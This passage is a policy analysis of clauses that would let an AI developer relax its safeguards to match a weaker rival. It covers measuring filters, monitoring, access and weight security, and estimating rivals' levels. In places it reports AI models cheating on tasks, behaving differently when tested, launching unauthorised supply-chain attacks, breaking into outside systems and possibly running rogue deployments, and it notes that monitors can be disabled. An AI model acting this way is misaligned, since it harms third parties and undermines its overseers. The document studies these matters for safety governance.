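Measuring a monitoring system takes at least two numbers: the share of serious misuse it detects and the time the company takes to act. The share detected depends on coverage. A monitor that catches 90% of the misuse in the traffic it examines, but examines only half of all traffic, detects 45% overall. A cruder monitor that examines everything and catches 70% detects more. Response time can reverse that ranking. If the company with the cruder monitor takes three days to suspend an account, a user who needs one afternoon will have finished by then. The share of serious misuse that a company stops within a fixed period, such as 24 hours, combines both numbers.

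OpenAI's possible tests include detection accuracy, targets for how fast human reviewers respond, and the reviewers' past performance against those targets. The number of false alarms also matters, because reviewers who receive thousands a day will miss real problems. Companies hold most of these figures internally, though outsiders can sometimes obtain them. The UK AI Security Institute has tested the internal monitors of frontier AI companies, and in November 2026 it published a case study on how the choice of attacks can make such a test misleading. If the attacks are clumsy, a monitor that catches them may look far more reliable than it is.

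Access controls decide who can use the dangerous capability. The natural measure of their strength is the resources an unvetted person needs to get in, or a banned person needs to get back in. OpenAI suggests having testers create accounts and recording how many they manage with a given amount of resources before anyone notices. The comparison should use each company's easiest way in. A company might check passports for its main product while offering a looser service that lets customers retrain the model. The UK AI Security Institute warns that such permissive access can introduce weaknesses that are hard to address.

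### Security of the weights

Developers rely on lists of practices most heavily for security. OpenAI's framework sets no performance threshold for the security practices it requires, even those that could in principle have one, such as encryption and exercises in which testers try to break in. This is because a filter can fail repeatedly in testing without doing harm, but a single real theft of the weights would be a disaster, so developers can't wait for one to measure their security.

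The usual solution is to rate security by the strongest attacker it should withstand. RAND, an American research institute, has a five-level scale that runs from amateurs to top-priority operations by the most capable states. Samwald and colleagues describe one such attacker: a non-state group comparable to ten experienced security professionals, with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and substantial hacking infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. An auditor can assess whether each developer's defences would hold against that group. This still requires judgement, but it is a much better measure than counting controls. The risk from dishonest employees needs a separate assessment, because the group starts with no access.

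Security levels only indicate order. Level 4 is not twice as good as level 2, so adding levels to hours or percentages produces a number without a clear meaning.

### Evidence on alignment

The last dimension is how well a developer checks that its model will not act harmfully on its own. One possible measure, from Gray Swan, is the share of runs in which a model cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon's figure was 8.0%. Another approach is to watch a model in a simulation. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

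These results describe the model's behaviour more than the quality of the developer's safeguards. They are also unreliable, because advanced models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a model that behaves well when observed may not do so elsewhere. A competitor-conditional clause does not depend much on a precise alignment score, because, as the first section explained, a rival's poorly controlled model does not make one's own less dangerous. A developer can use these measurements to learn from a careful rival, but it should not reduce its own safeguards because a rival scores badly.

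### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice already contains a formal way of comparing two models. According to the European Commission, the chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. A company that signs the code can skip some work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For instance, it may not need independent outside evaluators, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that it may not need to publish summaries of its safety documents.

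The company starts by choosing a safe reference model. The model must have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025, or have passed the full risk assessment. The company must also have "sufficient visibility" into the model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The code assumes that a company has this visibility into its own models, and into other developers' models if it holds all the information a full assessment would require, including the weights. There must also be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks unacceptable.

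The company then compares the new model with the reference model, one risk at a time. It must not foresee any way for the new model to cause the harm that differs materially from how the reference model could. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, beyond a negligible margin of error, although small capability gains that do not materially raise the risk are allowed. The company must also not know of any other difference between the models, including in their safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. It must leave a wide enough safety margin for missing information and measurement error. If the reference model later stops qualifying as a reference, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

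A competitor-conditional clause could not use this test unchanged. The test checks whether a new model is as safe as one already judged acceptable, but the clause compares a developer with a rival whose safeguards the developer considers unacceptable, so the rival's model would almost by definition not qualify as the reference. The benchmarks are also a poor fit because they mainly measure what a model can do, with lower scores counting as safer. Two equally capable models would score the same even if one had no safeguards.

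Several of its parts are still worth borrowing. The comparison covers one risk at a time and requires every score to pass, so a good result cannot offset a bad one. The visibility condition would stop a developer from relying on a rival it barely understands, and limited knowledge of the rival is always a problem for outside estimates. An adapted version might count a developer's safeguards against a given risk as more protective only if they beat the rival's on every relevant test by more than the likely error, and the developer knows of no other difference that would make its own model more dangerous.

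### What a government scale would add

Even with a good test, each company still uses its own labels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows that developers cover similar risks but sort them into different tiers, some by benchmark scores and others by numbered risk levels. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group, concluded that this variety had encouraged experiments but made it hard to compare how well developers reduce risk.

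*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have government agencies set common hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would be modeled on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories, and would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners working inside the companies would check the safeguards.

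For a matching clause, the main benefit would be a minimum that stays fixed when a rival cuts its safeguards. If the government required at least 0.80 for models of a given hazard level, the developer in the running example could not go below that, even with its rival at 0.60. With the scale, a company that stands to benefit from triggering the clause would also no longer decide whether a rival's model is dangerous enough to trigger it. Examiners with full access to several companies could run the same tests on each.

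Much would depend on how officials wrote the levels. If a level were a list of required controls, the two developers with safeguard levels of 0.90 and 0.44 could both comply. An American scale also might not bind a Chinese rival. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has its own principles for grading AI risks, in an appendix to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). In Britain, the parliamentary report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts defining harms and acceptable risks first on its list of regulatory gaps. Developers could end up with three common scales, which would still be fewer than they have now.

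### When the dimensions disagree

One company's safeguards are rarely all stronger than another's. A rival might have stronger filters than the developer but weaker security for its model weights. For simplicity, each safeguard gets a score from 0 to 1, equal to the share of attacks of its kind that it stops, and a weight for its importance.

| Dimension | Weight | Developer | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
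| Filters and refusals | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Monitoring | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Access | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Weight security | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The developer's weighted average is 0.83 and the rival's is 0.755. Under a clause that matched averages, the developer could lower its average by 0.075 by weakening any safeguards it chose. Filters have a weight of 0.3, so it could make the whole reduction there and lower their score by 0.25, from 0.80 to 0.55. The rival's poor security would then allow the developer to weaken its filters, the safeguard on which it is already far behind the rival.

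An average also lets a developer offset cuts to an important safeguard by adding a trivial one. Suppose the average included a warning message about illegal use, with a weight of 0.1, and the other weights shrank in proportion, so that weight security counted for 0.27. Adding the message could raise the score for that item from 0 to 1 and the average by 0.1. The developer could then cut its weight security score by 0.1 ÷ 0.27, or about 0.37, without changing the average. Its protection against theft would fall from 0.90 to 0.53, and the message would deter almost nobody. Better weights would reduce the cut that the message could offset, but any average with fixed weights lets a gain on one safeguard offset some loss on another.

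A weighted average can conceal a component that scored close to zero. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' policies using several layers of weighted averages, gives OpenAI's framework 16% for setting a risk tolerance. One component, with 80% of the weight, scored 20%, which accounts for the full 16%, so the rest must have scored about zero. This does little harm in a rating, where readers can look at the component scores, but a matching clause would use the total to decide how far a developer may lower its safeguards.

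Judging each company by its weakest dimension is a worse rule for lowering safeguards than using the average, although it avoids these trades and has some appeal because attackers look for the easiest way in. The rival's lowest score is 0.50, so the developer could lower all its scores to 0.50, including those for filters, monitoring and access controls, where the rival does at least as well as the developer.

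Matching dimension by dimension would let the developer lower only its weight security, from 0.90 towards 0.50. Its filters would have to stay at 0.80. On the strictest reading of OpenAI's promise to stay "more protective", the developer could not lower any safeguard until its filters had passed 0.95.

| Rule, with no margin | Lowest score for filters | Lowest score for weight security |
|---|---|---|
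| Weighted average | 0.55, if nothing else changes | 0.65, if nothing else changes |
| Weakest dimension | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dimension by dimension | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Even the cut in weight security is hard to justify. A rival's weak filters help attackers today, but its weak weight security helps them only if someone steals the model. Until then, attackers have no stolen substitute for the developer's model, so the developer's own security matters as much as ever. Theft of the developer's model would also undo its other safeguards, since a thief who runs it on his own machines faces no monitoring or identity checks. A sensible clause would exclude both weight security and alignment from matching.

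Dimension-by-dimension matching penalises companies for protecting themselves differently. A developer that serves only 200 vetted laboratories may not need filters as strict as those of a rival open to everyone. Samwald and colleagues say that equal or better results by other means deserve credit. A measure can give that credit by scoring safeguards together only when they block the same route to harm. Refusals, filters, monitoring and access controls all stand between a malicious user and dangerous help, and each can catch what the others miss. Testers can therefore attack the whole product and record how often and how quickly they succeed. Theft of the weights is a separate route, so it needs a separate score that good results elsewhere cannot offset.

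### Scoring open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and whoever does so largely controls its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute notes that users can cheaply undo the training that makes such a model refuse harmful requests, and can switch off any filters supplied with it. The developer can't patch weaknesses in copies it no longer hosts. Some developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models, but Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, can reverse this with fewer than 100 examples.

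Testing the model as released would therefore give far too high a score. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, recommends assessing the worst case after modification. It distinguishes four kinds of user, from ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools to teams with resources like a developer's own. The most skilled group matters even if it is tiny, because it can strip out the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else.

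On this approach, monitoring and access controls score zero once the weights are public, and only protections that survive modification count. The best candidate is removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained this way resisted retraining much better than models patched afterwards. But a user can still give the model the missing information in a document or let it search for it. A fair test would give a skilled team a fixed budget, documents and search tools, then measure how much dangerous help it could extract from the model.

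The paper proposes setting release thresholds by judging a model's capability, its likely users, its setting and society's resilience together, without a separate test for each. This may suit a developer that has time to debate whether to publish its own model, but it is a poor basis for a matching clause because outsiders could not check whether the developer had applied it honestly.

Proportional matching works poorly with open-weight models because most would score close to 0 against misuse. If a rival scores 0, exact matching lets the developer fall to 0 too, the same result as wholesale relaxation. Adding a margin of 0.05 would leave the developer stopping only one serious attempt in 20. Open-weight models are often less capable than the best closed ones, and adjusting for that can justify a higher minimum, but the adjustment disappears if an equally capable open-weight model is released.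 A matching clause should either set a fixed minimum that applies whatever open-weight rivals release, or exclude those rivals and rely on a direct assessment of how much risk a reduction would add.

Timing also affects the score. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more widely through its own service, and finally as downloadable weights. Z.AI's access controls would have earned some credit during the first two stages but lost it when the weights came out. Withdrawing the model would not have restored that credit, because copies would remain. A developer that had lowered its safeguards to match Z.AI's therefore could not expect Z.AI's to improve later.

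## Estimating a rival's level from outside

A developer can freely test its own model, but it has to judge a rival's safeguards from the rival's documents, experiments on the public product, and reports by any outside assessors the rival has let in. Some of this evidence makes the safeguards look stronger than they are and some makes them look weaker, so the estimate should be a range, often a wide one.

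### Published documents

A safety framework is the weakest evidence because it only describes what a company intends to do. Its wording is also often too vague to check. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major steps such as pausing development.

System cards, which developers publish alongside new models, and risk reports are better because they describe tests the company has run. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models. It covers tests of the monitors, the security of the weights and some important limitations. A rival can learn a good deal from this, but Anthropic chooses what to include and can make mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous report, from February, and found that the company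 had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but thought the report didn't give enough evidence to establish it.

Competitors nevertheless depend on these documents. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that companies learn about each other mainly from what they publish, because sharing detailed information privately is socially and legally difficult. Cotra, who works at METR, considers most of the companies' safety claims too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove.

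### Outside ratings

Several organisations turn this material into scores. In the framework study, written in December 2025, staff at the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each company on each criterion, so readers can dispute individual judgements. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

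These percentages reflect whether a framework contains particular commitments, not the level of a company's safeguards. The researchers acknowledge that they did not judge the quality of the commitments and that companies may not do what their documents describe.

The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, covers more than frameworks. A panel of experts gives each company letter grades using 33 indicators in six domains. Some indicators use results from safety benchmarks, but many concern policies, governance and what companies disclose.

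The ratings agree only roughly. In July 2025, both SaferAI's company ratings and the Index placed Anthropic first and OpenAI second. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 22% to 20%, whereas the Index gave Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. Their agreement on the top two is weaker evidence than it looks, because both organisations read many of the same public documents. A developer can use a rating to decide which of a rival's safeguards to examine more closely, but not as the figure that a matching clause needs.

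### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic's August report has a public version and a fuller private one, and the difference affected a reviewer's assessment of the company's monitoring. In the report, Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the private report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change any conclusions.

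The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. However, they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

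Anthropic publicly admitted that its monitoring did not cover all the work its models do as agents, and that there were simple ways to disable it. It described the specific weaknesses only in the private version of its report, which is reasonable, since a model or an intruder could exploit them. But a rival with only the public report would probably have rated Anthropic's monitoring too highly, and could not have told by how much. The verdict of low risk would not have helped the rival judge the monitoring either, since it rested mainly on the models' limited abilities.

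Withheld material does not always change an outside estimate this much. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found that Anthropic's redactions to an earlier report were justified on balance and accurately marked. But another section of the August report had a similar gap. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR read that version and other private data for its November review of the section. It agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

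### Testing the public product

Anyone with an account can attack a rival's product, and the results are the best evidence about its filters and refusals that an outsider can gather without the rival's help. The jailbreak comparisons in the previous section relied on such tests.

Monitoring is harder to test this way. A tester who gets a dangerous answer will record a success, but the rival may suspend the account an hour later, before a real attacker could have got any further. Testers can keep their accounts open and record when the rival reacts. If they ignore monitoring, they will underestimate the rival's safeguards. They may overestimate them if they rely on attacks that are easy to notice. The results also go out of date when the rival changes its filters, which it can do without telling anyone.

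### Companies testing each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more cooperative method in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own alignment and safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons, while OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models refused less often but made more errors.

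Two competitors agreed to publish unflattering results about each other, which is encouraging, but the exercise did not measure either company's safeguard level. To run the tests, both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, so the results mostly describe what the models themselves would do without the full set of filters and monitoring a customer would face. Each company also used its own tests, which makes their figures hard to compare.

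A third party can apply the same procedure to every developer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

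METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, although its project could have been an excellent basis for them. Companies could leave the project silently and could redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR also admitted that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These terms probably helped persuade four competitors to take part, but they also limit what a developer can learn from the report. It can learn about weaknesses across the industry, but not much about whether a given rival monitors its agents better than it does.

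### Assessors working inside the company

Assessors who work inside a company can see the most. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would bring in staff from four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) details what each would examine.

| Assessor | Subject | A limit on what outsiders will learn |
|---|---|---|
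| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a study of monitoring to follow | The first phase covers a single training run |
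| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo Research's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, and Transluce's staff will spend six weeks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the staff can ask for more access as they go, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact non-public information. However, Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, and it will give its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work. Without such explanations, anyone estimating OpenAI's safeguards from outside could not tell whether the assessors had found no problem or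 had been unable to look.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

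The subjects of the four assessments limit their use for a matching clause more than the access does. The assessments mostly concern whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether the company would notice if they didn't. None is designed to measure how well OpenAI's public filters resist someone seeking a biological weapon, or how well the company protects its weights. The planned study of monitoring comes closest to something a rival might match, but it may concern OpenAI's oversight of its own models more than of its customers.

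Giving an outside assessor deeper access does not guarantee that competitors will see the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data and let it share its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that it said "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic was withholding the evidence from the same developers who would need it for a matching clause.

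Published assessments can also be out of date. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI proposed for outside assessors include time for the company to fix problems before publication. This protects the public, but a rival may have fixed a weakness before the report describing it appears. A developer that took the report as current would then rate the rival too low.

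### Internal models and weight security

Models that a company uses only internally are among the hardest to assess, and their safeguards can be quite different from those on its public products. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told reporters that companies had often not switched on safeguards for internal models. He also thought that published evaluations might not represent how companies had used the models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI has acknowledged that it intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face.

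The difference can last for months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had left those filters off contractors' chats for eleven months. Outsiders would not have discovered the gap by attacking the public product during that time, and they know about it because Anthropic disclosed it.

Even a developer may not know everything about its own models. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and that the company found this set while assembling material for METR.

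The security of a rival's model weights is at least as hard to judge from outside. A company can't publish the details of its defences without helping thieves, and nobody can lawfully test them without permission. The absence of a known theft is weak evidence of good security, because a capable intruder would try to leave no trace. Without an independent audit, an outsider may only be able to say that a rival's security falls between levels 2 and 4 on RAND's five-level scale.

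### Two ways to get the rival wrong

Suppose a developer has promised to stay above a rival whose true safeguard level is 0.60. If the developer estimates the rival at 0.50, it may drop to 0.51, where 49 serious attempts in 100 would get through, compared with 40 on the rival's model. If it estimates the rival at 0.70, it has to stay above 0.70, even though the clause was meant to let it go lower.

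A developer that overestimates a rival's safeguards spends more money than it needs to and inconveniences some honest customers, but it can relax its own safeguards later if better evidence appears. If it underestimates them, it exposes the public to attacks that may be impossible to undo. A developer that wants to relax its safeguards benefits from a low estimate, and under a clause like OpenAI's, it makes that estimate itself.

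A developer could get a low estimate of its rival's safeguards without lying, by commissioning five fair tests and relying on the lowest result. If each test is equally likely to come out too high or too low, the chance that at least one of the five is too low is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. With 200 attempts in each test, the lowest result would be about 0.04 below the true value on average.

A developer could also treat a lack of evidence about a safeguard as evidence that the rival doesn't have it. Or it could judge a rival too harshly for disclosing its problems. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several uncomfortable disclosures in the August report, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A competitor that counted admissions like these against Anthropic, but assumed that a company that disclosed nothing had no such problems, would be ranking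 the two partly by how much they disclosed.

### Reporting a range

An estimate should therefore be a range, with a reason for each end. In a hypothetical test, skilled testers make 200 serious attempts on the rival's product and 80 succeed, which gives a level of 0.60. Chance alone could make this figure wrong by about 0.07 either way, using a 95% interval. The testers may also have missed a technique that real attackers know, which the developer assumes would raise the attackers' success rate by up to a fifth. But the rival may have monitoring that the testers could not see, which the developer assumes would stop up to a quarter of the successful attempts in time.

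| What the estimate allows for | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| The test result alone | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chance variation | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Attackers better than the testers | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Monitoring the testers could not see | 0.44 | 0.75 |

The assumptions about attackers and monitoring are judgements, so a developer should publish them with the range for others to challenge. It should also give the date, the model version and any safeguards it could not examine. Each later review needs a new range, because errors can build up if one cut in safeguards becomes the starting point for the next.

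A developer that wants to claim its safeguards are "more protective" should have to show that they are better than the high end of its rival's estimated range, 0.75 in this case. If it only had to beat the middle of a fair range, it could set its safeguards just above that point and be less protective than its rival about half the time. The developer's own level is also uncertain, though usually less so, and for the same reason it should use the low end of its own range.

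This rule gives a secretive rival credit for safeguards it may not have, which can seem unfair to a developer that is losing customers to it. The developer can try to reduce that credit by looking for better evidence. Ten times as many attempts would lower the high end of the estimate only from 0.75 to about 0.72, because most of the remaining doubt concerns monitoring. Reliable evidence that the rival's monitoring stops almost nobody would lower the high end to 0.67. If the evidence about the rival's weight security is consistent with anything from level 2 to level 4, the developer would have to exceed level 4 before claiming to be more protective, and few developers could relax their security while meeting that requirement.

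## Calculating how far safeguards may fall

A developer that knew its rival's safeguard level exactly would still have to work out how much harm lowering its own safeguards would do. That depends mainly on whether would-be attackers give up or go to the rival's model when the developer's model refuses to help them.

### A thousand attempts on two models

In a hypothetical year, people make 1,000 serious attempts to misuse two equally capable models. As in the earlier example, the developer's safeguard level is 0.90 and the rival's is 0.60. Switchers, who use whichever model is less protected, make 800 of the attempts. People tied to the developer's model, perhaps because they already have an account or don't know about the rival, make another 100, and people tied to the rival's model make the remaining 100.

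The switchers all choose the rival's model, where 40% of attempts succeed, so 320 of their attempts succeed. Another 10 attempts tied to the developer's model and 40 tied to the rival's also succeed, for a total of 370.

If the developer lowers its safeguards to 0.65, the switchers keep using the rival's model because it is still the easier target. Only the people tied to the developer's model benefit, succeeding 35 times instead of 10, which raises the total to 395. At 0.60, the total is 400. At 0, the developer's model is the easiest target, so all 800 switchers move to it and succeed, and the total jumps to 940.

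The results look much worse for matching if only 200 of the attempts come from switchers and 400 are tied to each model.

| Developer's level | Successes if 800 switch | Successes if 200 switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 370 | 280 |
| 0.65 | 395 | 380 |
| 0.60 | 400 | 400 |
| 0 | 940 | 760 |

Matching the rival exactly adds 30 successes (8%) if most misusers switch freely between models, and 120 (43%) if most don't. As long as the developer stays at or above the rival's level, the extra successes equal the attempts tied to its own model multiplied by the size of the cut (100 × 0.30 = 30, or 400 × 0.30 = 120). The rival's level only determines how far the developer can cut before the switchers move to its model.

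Once the switchers arrive, further cuts are far more harmful. With 800 switchers, each cut of 0.01 adds one success while safeguards are above the rival's level and nine when they are below it. A developer that aims for 0.60 and lands slightly under it therefore does much more damage than one that lands slightly over, which is a good reason to keep a margin above 0.60.

The calculation favors matching in one respect, because it assumes that each switcher uses only one model. Someone who fails on the rival's model can try the developer's next. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, the chance that both stop the same person is 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54, so 46% of switchers succeed. After exact matching, the chance is 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, so 64% succeed. With 800 switchers, matching then raises the total from 418 to 592, an increase of 174 instead of 30. If the people who get past one company's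 safeguards are exactly those who get past the other's, a second try gains them nothing and the increase is 30 again. The true increase is probably between 30 and 174.

### Whether misusers would really switch

Nobody has published a good estimate of how many people would switch to another AI model after a refusal. For decades, criminologists have studied the related question of whether offenders go elsewhere when someone makes a particular crime harder. They call this shift displacement.

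Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects. Those evaluations checked for displacement 572 times and found it in 26% of the checks, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*. In 27%, crime also fell outside the project's reach. The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, not the share of offenders who switched. The amount of crime displaced also tended to be small. In an earlier Dutch review of 55 studies, 22 found no displacement and none found as much crime displaced as prevented, according to the Center's *Step 12*.

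If attackers behaved like these offenders, the case for matching would be weak, because a developer's safeguards would be stopping many attacks that would not have happened elsewhere. But switching AI models is much easier than most of the changes in these studies. *Displacement*, the Dutch review, notes that offenders are most likely to switch when other targets are familiar or share the features that attracted them, and chatbots are very similar to one another. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds that committed criminals tend to look for new opportunities where casual ones give up, and a person trying to build a biological weapon is presumably committed. It also warns that studies may miss some displacement because offenders move to places with no data, as an attacker does when he leaves a monitored chatbot for a model on his own computer.

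Even the choice of crime statistic is debatable. If the model is the target, the relevant figure is for switching between targets, which evaluations found in 33% of 80 checks. If the model is a tool and the victim stays the same, the better comparison is a change of tactics, which evaluations found in 22% of 49 checks. Neither figure should be used in the calculation as the share of people who will switch, but together they are a reason to doubt any developer that assumes nearly everyone will.

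The switching share also differs between kinds of attacker. An experienced hacker probably knows several models and can run one of them at home. The novice described in OpenAI's High threshold for biology may know only the most famous chatbot. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. This should keep many novices away, although they could skip the retraining if a skilled team gave them a modified copy. A developer should therefore estimate the switching share separately for each type of misuse. It could start by checking which models people recommend on forums for trading jailbreaks.

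The total number of attempts may also change, because news that a famous model has become more helpful could tempt people who would otherwise never have tried. If 100 more people tried the developer's model with safeguards at a level of 0.65, 35 of them would succeed. That is more than the 25 extra successes from the cut itself when 800 of the original misusers switch.

### When one model can do more damage

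So far, a successful misuse of either model has counted as equally harmful. The harm ratio, *h*, allows for a difference. It is the expected harm from one successful misuse of the developer's model divided by the expected harm from one successful misuse of the rival's. If 1 in 100 people who got past the developer's safeguards went on to build a working weapon, compared with 1 in 200 who got past the rival's, and the weapons were equally deadly, *h* would be 2.

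A misuser who wants to do as much harm as possible, and knows what each model can do, will weigh the chance of getting through against the value of the help. The developer's model becomes the more attractive of the two once

(1 − *s*) × *h* > (1 − *r*).

The matching point is the level at which the two sides are equal:

*s* = 1 − (1 − *r*) / *h*.

With *r* = 0.60 and *h* = 2, the developer's safeguards must stop at least 1 − 0.40/2 = 0.80 of attempts. Each success on the developer's model does twice the harm, so at most 20 in 100 attempts may get through, half the rival's 40.

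| Harm ratio | Matching point when the rival is at 0.60 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.90 |

At a ratio of 4, the developer is already at its matching point and has no room to cut its safeguards. Above 4, its model is more attractive than the rival's even at 0.90, so the rival's poor safeguards don't justify any cut.

Copying the rival's level while ignoring the harm ratio can be very damaging. With 800 switchers and *h* = 2, and with harm measured in units of one successful misuse of the rival's model, total harm is 380 when the developer is at 0.90 and 400 at the matching point of 0.80. It rises to 670 at 0.65 and to 760, double the starting figure, at the rival's level of 0.60. The number of successful attempts would be misleading here because it falls from 370 to 355 when the developer goes from 0.90 to 0.65, even though harm rises. This happens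 because the switchers have moved to a model that stops slightly more of them but helps the rest do twice as much damage.

Some misusers won't know which model gives better help and will use the one that refuses less. They would stay with the rival until the developer's safeguards fell to 0.60, so 0.80 is a cautious floor for them. Caution seems right, since people who share jailbreaks also tell each other which models are worth jailbreaking.

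Estimating *h* is hard. The most direct method would be a controlled trial in which similar groups of volunteers attempt harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps, each group using one of the two models with its safeguards off. The rival's model should be set up as a capable attacker would set it up, or the trial will overstate the ratio. If the evidence supports anything from 1 to 2, the developer should use 2, just as it should use the high end of its estimate of the rival's level, and for the same reason. With *h* = 2 and the rival at 0.75, the top of the range in the previous section's example, the matching point would be 0.875, which would leave almost no room for a cut.

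A ratio below 1 means the rival's model is more dangerous. At a ratio of 0.5, the developer could lower its safeguards to 0.20 without attracting any switchers. But people tied to its model would still benefit from the cut, and OpenAI's clause would not permit it because 0.20 is less protective than 0.60.

### OpenAI's two tests can give different answers

OpenAI may adjust its safeguards only if overall risk does not meaningfully rise and its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. A developer with safeguards at 0.65 always meets the second condition if its rival's are at 0.60. If their models are equally dangerous, lowering safeguards to that level adds 25 successful misuses when 800 misusers switch and 100 when 200 do. With a harm ratio of 2 and 800 switchers, it adds the equivalent of 290 successful misuses. Few people would call that 76% increase in harm insignificant, even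 though the developer's safeguards stay more protective than its rival's throughout.

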